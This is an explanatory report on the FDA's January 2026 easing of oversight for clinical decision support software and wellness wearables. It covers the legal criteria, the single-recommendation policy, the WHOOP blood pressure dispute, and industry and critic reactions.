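# Reactions to the FDA's January 2026 easing of digital health oversight

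## What did the FDA change in January 2026?

On 6 January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, published new versions of two documents that tell companies which digital health products it will regulate as medical devices. One covers clinical decision support (CDS) software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's condition. The other covers general wellness products, such as fitness trackers, which are low-risk and which their makers intend only to support a healthy lifestyle. They replaced versions from 2022 and 2019, respectively. Both let companies sell more products without the FDA's review, and the agency issued them without first asking for public comment. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced them the same day at the Consumer Electronics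 Show (CES), an annual technology trade fair in Las Vegas.

### Devices, review and guidance

US law defines a medical device largely by its purpose. The definition, which appears in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers any instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. It also covers articles intended to affect the body's structure or functions. The FDA judges intent from a product's labels, advertising, user interface and functions. Two wristbands with the same optical sensor can therefore have different legal statuses if one is sold for managing high blood pressure and the other for tracking workouts.

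A company that sells a medical device must register with the FDA, list the product, follow rules on labelling and manufacturing quality, and report certain injuries and malfunctions. Many devices also need premarket review, in which the FDA assesses the device before it is sold. The most common route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

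The two January documents are guidance, which sets out the FDA's "current thinking" and binds neither the agency nor the public. A company may take a different approach if it satisfies the law. Guidance cannot change the law, but companies use guidance to plan because it indicates where the agency intends to act.

The FDA can announce in guidance that it will use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements against a product that may still legally be a device. This is a weaker position for a company than exclusion from the legal definition of a device, because the agency can change its mind. Device law does not apply to the types of decision support software that Congress has excluded. The health secretary can bring such software back under the law only by issuing a final order, after notice and a comment period, finding that it would be reasonably likely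 to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The four criteria

Congress created the exclusion for CDS software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software must meet four criteria to count as "non-device CDS", which is exempt from device law. If it fails any of them, it is a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets each criterion and gives dozens of examples, including those below.

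- Criterion 1 limits the data that go in. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system. Software that takes a laboratory glucose result and a diagnosis of pre-diabetes, and lists possible next steps for the doctor, passes. Software that checks the output of a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes for low blood sugar fails.
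- Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines. A potassium result in a patient's electronic record passes. A file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine fails.
- Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, and the FDA adds that it must not replace or direct that person's judgement. Software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and gives the doctor a prioritised list of treatments passes. Software that calculates an insulin dose for a diabetic patient fails, because the user is the patient.
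- Criterion 4 requires independent review: the clinician must be able to examine the basis of a recommendation and so not rely primarily on the software. Software that ranks cancer drugs from a database of clinical studies can pass if it supplies the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. Software that ranks depression treatments from a similar database fails if it does neither.

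Every example that the FDA marks as failing Criterion 2 also fails Criterion 1. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, while the scan itself is an image, so software can stay outside device law if it analyzes the report but not if it analyzes the scan. Repeated measurements are harder to classify. Routine vital signs from separate clinic visits generally do not count as a pattern, but five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable heart monitor do.

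Criterion 3 covers a wide range of professionals, including nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers, but not patients or family carers. Decision support aimed at patients or carers remains a device, although other FDA policies may exempt some of it from enforcement.

The January revision loosened the FDA's reading of several criteria. In 2022 the agency counted patient information as "medical information" only if clinicians normally discuss that kind of information with each other or with patients. Information that fails that test can now qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care. For criterion 4, the FDA now asks makers to summarize the software's general approach in detail suited to the user, and to avoid overloading clinicians with information. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a lawyers' commentary published two days after the announcement,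 Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) welcomed the change to criterion 4 because the earlier disclosure demands had seemed "virtually impossible to meet". They thought the new wording on patterns clarified the old position more than it changed it. The largest change was to criterion 3.

### Software that gives one recommendation

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted criterion 3 narrowly. According to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, software met the criterion only if it offered information and options, gave no specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output, did not support time-critical decisions, and did not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. A tool failed the second condition if it produced, in the FDA's words, "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options".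 A program could therefore escape device law if it listed three antibiotics, but not if it named only one.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*, the FDA reasoned that a clinician given several recommendations has to use judgement to choose among them, while a single recommendation more clearly sways the decision. The agency applied the same logic to risk scores. Its 2022 interpretation treated a patient's probability of having or developing a specific disease as a specific output, so software that gave one did not meet the agency's criterion.

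Opponents of this reading filed a citizen petition, a formal request that an agency change its position. The FDA denied the petition in January 2025 and defended the 2022 text. A year later, it loosened some of the positions it had defended, according to a National Law Review article.

The 2026 guidance drops the passages on single outputs and on risk scores. It replaces them with the single-recommendation policy, under which the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

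The policy does not make such software non-device CDS. The FDA still holds that software giving a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output fails criterion 3, and software that fails a criterion is a device. A tool that names one antibiotic may therefore remain a device in law, subject to rules on registration, manufacturing quality, injury reports and premarket review that the FDA chooses not to enforce. Some accounts blur this distinction. Arnold & Porter's law firm advisory, *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), lists the FDA's examples as software that "could satisfy Criterion 3", whereas the FDA presents them as software that meets the criteria in every other respect. Gonzalez and Newberger more accurately treat the policy as enforcement discretion. They could not see why the FDA had chosen this over a broader reading of the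 criterion, since the immediate result for developers is the same, but they noted that the agency can later withdraw its discretion.

The FDA also does not define "clinically appropriate". The closest it comes to a test is an example in which software that usually offers several possible diagnoses may offer just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

### The FDA's example: predicting heart trouble

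The first example under the policy is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, for a clinician to consider. It uses the patient's weight, current and past smoking, blood pressure, and a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

The tool meets the first two criteria because its inputs are single measurements and facts from the patient's history. These are ordinary medical information, and the tool analyses no image, signal or pattern. The clinician also has time to review the basis of the prediction, if the maker supplies it. But the tool fails the third criterion because it gives one specific output, a risk. In 2022 that alone would have brought it under the FDA's oversight. Under the 2026 policy, the FDA will not enforce the rules against it. The example stretches the policy's wording somewhat,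 because a risk score is a number, not a choice between treatments. But the FDA put it first on the list, so risk scores can clearly qualify.

The agency then alters the tool in two ways, and each alteration brings regulation back.

In one version the tool also uses data on genetic variants whose relevance to the recommendation nobody has established. The FDA does not say which criterion this version fails, but its general interpretation of the criteria suggests two. It treats datasets of sequence variants as patterns, which criterion 1 rules out, and under criterion 2 it expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of medical information. Failing either would exclude this version from the policy, which covers only software that meets all the other criteria.

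The other version uses the same inputs but predicts an event within the next 24 hours. This makes the decision time-critical, meaning so urgent that the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the software's advice. The tool therefore doesn't meet the requirement for independent review and doesn't qualify for enforcement discretion.

Gonzalez and Newberger pointed out that the FDA gives no cut-off for how far ahead a tool must predict to avoid regulation. The shortest window it expressly accepts is 90 days, in an example about lung transplants, so it is unclear whether a tool that predicts events over a week or a month would be regulated.

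The remaining examples also pair an acceptable tool with a version that goes too far. In several, the FDA expects a clinician to review, revise and finalise the output.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against software that: | It will still regulate a version that: |
|---|---|
| recommends a treatment plan for a patient with diagnosed cognitive impairment, based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences | also analyses PET scan images |
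| recommends one FDA-approved antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines | analyses the image itself, or uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |
| assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | does this for acute back pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate care |
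| estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

### The reissue of 29 January

The FDA reissued the CDS guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing the 6 January version with a correction concerning time-critical software. In 2022 the agency had dealt with urgency under criterion 3. On 6 January it moved urgency to criterion 4, along with its passage on automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on an automated suggestion. Gonzalez and Newberger found that one reference to "time-critical" had remained under criterion 3. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), written by lawyers at Polsinelli, also noted leftover wording and suggested that it might be an oversight.

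The reissue seems to have been a correction. On the last page, the FDA describes a "minor correction" on pages 13 and 14, which deletes a reference to time-critical decision-making so that the text agrees with the 6 January update. The agency does not quote the deleted words. Its three-part reading of criterion 3 now does not mention urgency, but Arnold & Porter had already reported that reading in the same form on 21 January, so the deleted reference was probably elsewhere on those pages.

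No other substantive difference is apparent. The passages that lawyers quoted from the 6 January text, including the single-recommendation policy and the heart example, match the later version.

The correction also leaves the treatment of urgent software unchanged. Under criterion 4 the FDA does not accept software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision". Software that searches a patient's records for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is still a device. So is software that uses a radiologist's report to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. In these examples the FDA still writes that the software fails "Criterion 3 or 4", although it has removed urgency from its explanation of criterion 3. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) had already concluded that the 6 January text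 did not change the agency's overall approach to time-critical software and still did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical.

### What a wearable may report

The second document deals with products that people buy for themselves, and its basic policy predates 2026. The policy applies to products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low risk to users and others. The FDA does not intend to examine such a product to decide whether it is a device or, if it is, whether it complies with device rules. Part of this policy rests on the Cures Act, which excludes healthy-lifestyle software from the device definition if it is unrelated to disease. For physical products that are legally devices, the policy rests on the agency's decision not to enforce those rules. The FDA warns that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

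In 2026 the agency widened the range of body measurements that can qualify. A wearable may now estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen) or blood glucose as a general wellness product. It must use non-invasive sensing, such as an optical sensor, and the maker must intend the readings solely for wellness. The FDA sets six further conditions. The product:

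- does not pierce the skin and is not an implant;
- involves no technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply, as lasers may;
- is not for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition;
- is not a substitute for a device that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved;
- makes no claims and gives no outputs that prompt or guide specific clinical action;
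- shows no values that mimic those used in clinical care, unless validation, such as the maker's own testing or peer-reviewed studies, supports them.

A product that meets these conditions may show numbers, ranges and trends, and relate them to sleep, exercise, stress or recovery. It may also suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading falls outside the range suited to wellness use. That message must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or cite a clinical threshold, and the product must not issue continuing alerts to manage a condition. A product also falls outside the policy if its maker advertises it as "medical grade" or claims clinical accuracy for it.

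Two of the FDA's new examples qualify. One is a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help users assess activity and recovery, provided its blood pressure values have been validated. Six months earlier, the FDA had sent the wearable maker WHOOP a warning letter about a very similar feature. The other product estimates electrolyte balance, lactate and haemoglobin for elite athletes, and its label restricts it to exercise and fitness.

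A third FDA example describes a glucose monitor that the wellness policy does not cover. The maker markets it as a way to understand the body's response to food and warns people with diabetes or pre-diabetes not to use it. But it measures glucose with microneedles that penetrate the outer layer of the skin, so it is not low risk. Glucose readings qualify only when the sensor stays outside the body. At least one outlet, Fierce Healthcare, wrongly reported that blood glucose monitors for assessing nutritional choices fall into the wellness category.

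Makers have much discretion in how they meet the validation condition. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the FDA does not define which values "mimic" clinical ones or what counts as adequate validation. The agency also does not intend to examine these products, so it does not plan to check the evidence before they go on sale.

### Makary's announcement

Makary presented the changes in a speech at CES, a video on X and a television interview. In the video, quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, he spoke of an "AI revolution" and said the two documents would "promote more innovation with AI and medical devices".

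He argued that the 2022 rules on software for clinicians had backfired. According to Ropes & Gray's detailed account of the CES speech, he said the rules on single recommendations and risk scores had "forced" developers to "build dumber software". He predicted that ending that incentive would bring "hundreds of millions of dollars of investment off the sidelines". He also objected to the idea that the FDA should guard against clinicians following the computer instead of using their own judgement. He said the agency should be "less paternalistic" and trust clinicians to do right by their patients.

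On wearables, he argued for consistency. The FDA had allowed some wellness products to measure pulse rate and oxygen saturation but not other things, and this "didn't always make a lot of sense from the outside", he said in the speech, as reported in The Daily Upside's *Wearable Devices Dominate CES as FDA Loosens Rules*. He wanted "clear lanes" for consumer-grade and medical-grade products so that developers would no longer have to guess.

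The FDA commissioner described the policy more broadly in a television interview, reported in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He said that companies whose device or software is "simply providing information" could operate without FDA regulation. The "only stipulation" was that they make no medical-grade claims, because the FDA did not want people changing their medicines based on an estimate. Asked whether the wearables are accurate, he answered, "let's let the market decide". In his view, an old model in which the FDA puts "a rubber stamp" on a product did not suit software that keeps improving.

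The guidance documents allow less than these remarks suggest. The FDA still regulates a sepsis alarm, even though it only provides information. A wearable must meet all the conditions above, not just avoid claiming to be medical grade, and the FDA asks for validation when readings look like clinical ones rather than leaving accuracy to the market. At CES Makary also described an AI tool that helps doctors with colonoscopy images and said "we're not going to stop you from using it", but software that analyses medical images remains a device under criterion 1. Ropes & Gray found such comments hard to reconcile with the guidance and thought they might point to further guidance or to the FDA's enforcement priorities.

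The guidance documents barely mention AI, although the announcement featured it prominently. The CDS guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, in a list of methods that a maker might summarise for clinicians, and the wellness guidance does not mention AI. The same rules apply whether a recommendation comes from a published formula or a neural network. Makary said at CES that the FDA was working on a separate regulatory framework for AI that would put more weight on monitoring products after they reach the market, and that he intended to cut the number of the agency's digital health guidance documents by at least half.

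## Why did device makers and software developers welcome the change?

Wearable makers had the most immediate reason to welcome the change. WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, had been under an FDA warning letter since July 2025 over Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates users' blood pressure daily. Its spokesperson, quoted in MedTech Dive's *FDA exempts more wearable, AI features from oversight*, said the new guidance should "help resolve long-standing uncertainty" about the line between wellness information and medical diagnosis. Tom Hale, chief executive of Oura, which makes a sensor ring and is developing its own blood pressure feature, wrote on LinkedIn that regulation needs to recognise "the difference between early awareness and medical diagnosis".

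The Consumer Technology Association, the trade group that runs CES and has more than 1,200 member companies, took the same view. Rene Quashie, its vice president of digital health, told Fierce Healthcare that wearable makers had long complained of red tape and of confusion over the line between medical and wellness products. He thought Makary had clarified that line "significantly" and predicted "a slew of innovative tools" within two years. He was not troubled by the lack of a public comment period because he felt the agency had been talking to companies and associations more than it had under past administrations. Several of the outlet's sources considered the wellness change more significant than the change for clinicians' software.

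WHOOP has since benefited from the change, as the FDA closed its case on 17 June 2026. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), the agency cited both WHOOP's changes to the feature and the updated wellness guidance as grounds for not enforcing device rules against it. According to Healthcare Dive, the company had adjusted the boundaries on the feature's dial so that users would not think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. Will Ahmed, WHOOP's chief executive, called the outcome "a major development" in a post reproduced in SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. He wrote that many experts had told the company its only option was to remove the feature. WHOOP kept it on sale throughout. The FDA's decision covers only the modified version, and the agency did not discuss the feature's accuracy in the letter.

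AdvaMed, the main trade body for medical device makers, had other priorities. On 23 February it wrote to the health department, which had asked how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care (AdvaMed, 2026). AdvaMed wanted oversight that is "transparent, predictable, and capable of keeping pace" with technology, and it wanted the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of medical devices. It credited the agency's existing rules with giving patients and clinicians access to trustworthy products. The relief it requested was mostly within the existing system, such as more flexible approval of planned software updates and lighter documentation for older and simpler kinds of machine learning. Its priorities probably differed because many AdvaMed members already sell FDA-reviewed products, so they gain less from an exemption than newcomers do.

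### The backlash against the 2022 guidance

Developers of software for clinicians had been complaining about the FDA's 2022 guidance for more than three years. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, wrote that it had "set a dismal record for pushback". Most of the anger was about the requirement that software offer a list of options, which the FDA had defended as a guard against automation bias.

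Critics replied that the law contains no such condition. The Cures Act refers to software "supporting or providing recommendations", and the law firm Covington thought the FDA had put significant weight on the plural. In *Unpacking FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022), published within weeks of the guidance, Covington's lawyers warned that developers might present several options even where one was best. They also found it hard to reconcile the FDA's rule with its own examples. The agency listed drug-interaction and allergy alerts as non-device CDS, yet such an alert generally gives one specific output and may appear when time is short.

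Under the 2022 reading, a developer whose software found only one suitable drug had a reason to add weaker alternatives. Danzis and Dworkin, lawyers at Covington, summarised the industry's complaint in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (2026) as being forced to "engineer artificial choice into tools". *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, similarly described a need to "engineer around" single recommendations. Neither firm names a product that padded its output or estimates how many did, so it is unclear how common the practice was.

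The organised opposition came from the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, formed in 2012 to influence the FDA's policy on this software. Its members include traditionally unregulated software developers and makers of IT infrastructure and regulated devices, according to FDAnews' *Coalition Challenges FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance*. The coalition filed the first petition against the guidance on 6 February 2023. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports the coalition's argument that if software is transparent enough for clinicians to reach their own conclusions, any mistake they make is a matter of medical practice, which state boards regulate, and the FDA has no role. The coalition's general counsel, Bradley Merrill Thompson, said the petition would also give companies legal cover by helping them show that they were following their own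 reading of the law in good faith.

In July 2023, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition. She argued that the guidance violated the First Amendment because it restricted the information that reaches doctors and therefore what they can tell patients. Medmarc, which insures device companies, describes both petitions in its commentary *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*.

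In April 2024, Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who was then the senior Republican on the Senate health committee and now chairs it, wrote to Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner at the time (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He argued that Congress had exempted software that supplements a clinician's decisions, and he accused the FDA of ignoring "this congressional directive" and widening its authority without identifying a likelihood of serious harm. He worried that small practices that had built their own tools might count as device makers. He also asked what evidence the FDA had reviewed on automation bias, whether it had any reports of patients harmed, and how many such tools it had found to be devices before it finalised the guidance.

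He objected partly because the FDA had made a major policy change through guidance, without giving the public a chance to comment. The agency did much the same in January 2026. *Stranger Things* (2026), from Thompson's firm, Epstein Becker Green, noted that opponents of the new policy could exploit this. But *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, from the insurer Medmarc, found that the 2026 version had not provoked a comparable backlash.

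Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, made a broader argument in a medical journal in early 2025. He feared that adding an AI function to an electronic medical record could turn the whole system into a device that needed premarket review (Craven, 2025, *Gottlieb*). He wanted the agency to look at how software presents its analysis to clinicians instead of trying to predict how they would use it. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, disagreed and told Craven that the FDA should oversee all AI tools used in delivering care, because so little is known about how AI affects medical decisions. He thought the industry should want this, since doctors and patients would have more confidence in products whose data the FDA had checked.

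Developers were divided too. When the coalition petitioned in 2023, MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health and the Mayo Clinic considered the 2022 guidance helpfully clear. Bayesian Health makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic was developing algorithms to find heart conditions in electrocardiograms. Neither had much to gain from a looser rule on lists, because a sepsis alarm and a tool that analyses heart signals would remain devices however many options they displayed.

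The coalition had asked the FDA to accept that software may recommend a single treatment and that urgency should not automatically make software a device. The agency granted the first request through enforcement discretion but effectively refused the second.

### Cost, speed and investment

Orrick told clients that the single-recommendation policy could "lower transaction costs, accelerate time-to-market and unlock investment", but gave no figures. A company that does not have to prepare a submission clearly saves money and time. The total saving is harder to estimate because it depends on how many products would otherwise have gone through review and by which route.

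AdvaMed's letter gives some idea of the risk that companies avoid. More than 80% of 510(k) submissions succeed each year. A device with no predecessor on the market may instead need De Novo review, which is intended for products of low to moderate risk. The FDA grants fewer than half of De Novo requests and has authorised only about 450 devices this way since 1997. A developer with an unfamiliar product could reasonably fear rejection. But these figures cover all medical devices and do not show how many decision support tools would have needed De Novo review.

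Makary put more emphasis on predictability. "Industry wants clear guidance, markets like predictability, investors want predictability," he said on Fox Business, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (2026). The argument has some support for wearables, because companies now have detailed examples to follow and WHOOP's case ended in line with them. The argument is weaker for clinical software. Danzis and Dworkin thought that companies making long-term investments would have to consider whether a later administration would keep the policy. Developers also can't be sure that their tools qualify while the FDA leaves "clinically appropriate" undefined. The promised hundreds of millions of dollars were Makary's forecast, and investors with these doubts might well wait.

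Business groups have looked to well-calibrated rules, as well as fewer rules, to attract capital. The FDA later asked for views on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or other content. In its October response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could chill investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber also reported that the more than fifty leaders from government, industry and health care it met in July wanted clearer regulation and sustained work on building trust.

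Payment may matter as much as regulation. AdvaMed argued that Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers 67 million people, has no clear and consistent policy on paying for AI software, and that this significantly limits patients' access. Exemption from FDA review doesn't solve that problem and could even be a disadvantage, because several of the payment reforms AdvaMed proposed would apply to software the FDA regulates. A product that skips review may reach the market sooner, but hospitals may then have no way to bill for it.

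### Clearer outputs

The claim that software will become more useful has the most direct support in the policy's text, which removes a reason for developers to pad their software's answers. Covington thought the old approach made it hard for developers to both satisfy the FDA and follow established clinical practice. Medmarc said the 2022 disclosure demands may have been especially hard to meet for machine learning.

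These are reasonable arguments about design, but neither Covington nor Medmarc cites a test of whether clinicians decide better with one recommendation than with a list. A single recommendation is quicker to read and leaves out poor alternatives. But a list prompts clinicians to compare options, which is why the FDA originally wanted one. The value of the change depends on how often the single recommendation is right and whether clinicians notice when it is wrong.

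The best argument for the change is that clinicians may turn to general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed for clinical work, if specialised products are held back. *Invest in FDA's Use and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, a USC Schaeffer Center paper written before the revision, made this argument and reported stakeholders' concern that developers were making software less useful to avoid review. It cited a survey in which a majority of physicians said they used such chatbots in clinical decisions, including for help with diagnosis and for checking drug interactions. The survey shows that the alternative to a specialised tool is often a chatbot, which weakens the case for strict rules on specialised tools alone. But doctors might have adopted chatbots anyway because they are cheap and easy to use, so the survey does not establish that the 2022 guidance drove them to do so.

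### Wider access and lower spending

Free-market commentators made the largest claims. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*, published later in January, that the guidance was already benefiting companies and consumers. Its main example was Doctronic, an AI service that had just begun renewing prescriptions in Utah for $4 each. It also listed ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their health data to OpenAI's chatbot, and a similar product from Anthropic.

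None of these examples is good evidence for the January policy. Reason itself explained that the FDA had left Doctronic alone largely because the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine, which was also true before the guidance changed. The OpenAI and Anthropic products are for patients, and the revised guidance on decision support offers no new exemption for patient software. Both companies announced their products within days of the FDA's documents, so they must have built them under the old rules. The examples do show that AI can make some services cheap and easy to reach. A $4 refill is convenient for someone who would otherwise pay for an appointment, although the price does not show whether the renewals are appropriate.

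Reason suggested that the FDA's approach could help rein in health spending, and cited savings of $200 billion to $360 billion a year. It took the figure from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who attributed it to "medical science experts". The numbers match those in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*, a January 2023 economics paper by Nikhil Sahni, George Stein and Rodney Zemmel of the consultancy McKinsey, and the Harvard economist David Cutler.

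By one estimate, wider adoption of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The estimate assumes that hospitals, doctors' practices and insurers adopt a set of specific uses within five years, with the technology available at the time, and that neither quality nor access suffers. Many of those uses have little to do with advice on treatment. Two examples, planning the use of operating theatres and processing insurance claims, did not need the FDA's permission before 2026.

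The figure is therefore a projection of what widespread adoption might save across the whole health system, not an estimate of what the January guidance will save. Decision support for clinicians could account for only part of those savings. AI has improved a great deal since early 2023, so the technical potential may now be larger. Insurers and patients may not benefit, however, because a hospital that cuts its costs does not have to lower its prices.

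Reason also wrote that hospital readmissions might fall and that doctors might detect disease earlier. In support, it cited a federal estimate that 90% of the country's $4.1 trillion in annual health spending goes to people with chronic and mental health conditions. The estimate shows how much money is at stake, but it is not evidence that a wearable or an on-screen recommendation would reduce that spending.

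### Does the software improve care?

If decision support makes patients better off, then delaying it harms their health as well as costing money, and the case for lighter rules is much stronger. Some of the evidence offered for this benefit is indirect. The USC researchers cited a study in which a commercial chatbot significantly outperformed doctors who were using conventional tools to make a diagnosis. That study compared software with doctors, but the FDA's exemption is for software that advises doctors, and good advice improves care only if the doctor knows when to take it.

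*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a large study of that arrangement in ordinary clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care chain in Nairobi, Kenya. OpenAI, whose language model powered the tool, AI Consult, was a partner in the research. AI Consult works in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record, checking the entries for possible mistakes. It interrupts only when it finds a potentially serious one, and the clinician remains free to disagree.

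The researchers compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. All who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial.

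This is much better evidence than a test on written cases, because the patients were real and the clinicians were working under normal pressure. But while the records showed fewer errors, there was no measurable difference in how patients later said they felt. The physicians who rated the visits worked from written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look somewhat better than it was. The results also come from one chain of clinics, whose managers worked hard to get staff to use the tool. The researchers considered that effort necessary to the result, so a hospital that switches on similar software without it should expect less improvement.

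The gains at Penda did not depend on lighter American regulation, since the study took place outside the FDA's jurisdiction and before the guidance changed. The tool also worked differently from the software that the single-recommendation policy covers. Clinicians made their own decision first and AI Consult then checked it for problems, whereas clinicians using a program that starts by proposing one treatment have to do the checking themselves. The Kenyan results are a good reason to want well-designed decision support in more clinics, but they would support a faster review process about as well as an exemption from review.

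## Should a wearable report blood pressure without FDA review?

The FDA gave opposite answers to this question within six months. In July 2025 it told WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was a medical function and not low-risk. In January 2026 it described a wristband that estimates blood pressure and does not need review. The January guidance included no new evidence on accuracy, and specialists still disagree about how to test such devices.

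### From warning letter to exemption

WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights needs an ordinary reading from an inflatable cuff only at setup, for calibration. It then estimates blood pressure each morning from the user's heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep. It shows systolic pressure, when the heart beats, and diastolic pressure, when the heart rests.

FDA officials met WHOOP twice in May 2025, and on 14 July the agency sent the company a warning letter, which SGB Media reprinted. WHOOP had argued that its blood pressure feature was for wellness and that the Cures Act therefore excluded it from the definition of a device. The FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", meaning low and high blood pressure, and that WHOOP's disclaimers could not change this. The FDA had already cleared similar products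 as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosing either condition.

The agency also objected to how WHOOP presented the feature. A green, yellow and orange gauge showed a target range, and the company promised "medical-grade" insights on its website. The FDA said it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, but it did not say how many.

Finally, the FDA argued that the feature would fall outside the wellness policy even if its purpose were wellness, because a wrong reading could leave someone with untreated hypertension. This argument does not depend on the "inherently associated" theory, the part lawyers attacked. FDA Law Blog's *Blood Pressure Rising* described that theory as a break with the precedent that a product's status depends on what its maker claims for it. WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg's *Whoop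 Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

The FDA then extended its warning to every brand. Its safety communication of 16 September, *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025), told consumers to avoid unauthorised blood pressure features on smartwatches and smart rings, and stated that the wellness policy did not cover these features. FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) pointed out the "disconnect" between this position and that of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who wanted every American to have a wearable within four years.

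The January guidance abandoned that position. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that it "guts" the warning letter, and Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) called the change a "course correction". At an online town hall on 11 February, FDA officials described the new text as a clarification and said the policy's basic tenets had not changed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, said the guidance "clarifies and somewhat expands" the range of products that qualify. For blood pressure, the lawyers' descriptions are more accurate, because the FDA had told the public four months earlier that these products did not qualify.

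The FDA reached its new position largely by assessing a different risk. In the warning letter, it considered what might happen to a person who believed a wrong number. In the January example, it considers whether the sensing technology itself is dangerous without special controls, and an optical sensor on the wrist plainly isn't. The agency asks for validated values but does not answer its earlier argument about false readings. It also kept the advice, which it had used against WHOOP, that companies consider whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type. It still regulates blood pressure monitors that people use for medical purposes.

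The FDA has not explained how far the WHOOP dispute influenced the guidance. A lawyer and the head of a digital health group told Fierce Healthcare they believed the dispute and the guidance were connected. *WHOOP, There It Is* (Karow, 2026), a commentary by a medical device consultant, reports that WHOOP had also appealed to Kennedy. Neither account establishes that Kennedy intervened.

### Companies that went through review

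Apple obtained FDA clearance for its Hypertension Notification Feature through the 510(k) process on 11 September 2025, five days before the safety communication. Aktiia, a Swiss company, had obtained clearance in July for a wristband now called the Hilo Band. The wristband was the first cuffless blood pressure monitor that the FDA had cleared for sale over the counter, according to Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026). Honigman expected the new policy to frustrate companies that had gone through review for comparable products.

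Clearance still has commercial value. Apple's feature warns users about a named disease, which a wellness product may not do, so the January policy would not have exempted it from review. A cleared monitor can also be sold for medical use. But a shopper comparing two wristbands that both show blood pressure may not realise that the FDA has reviewed only one of them.

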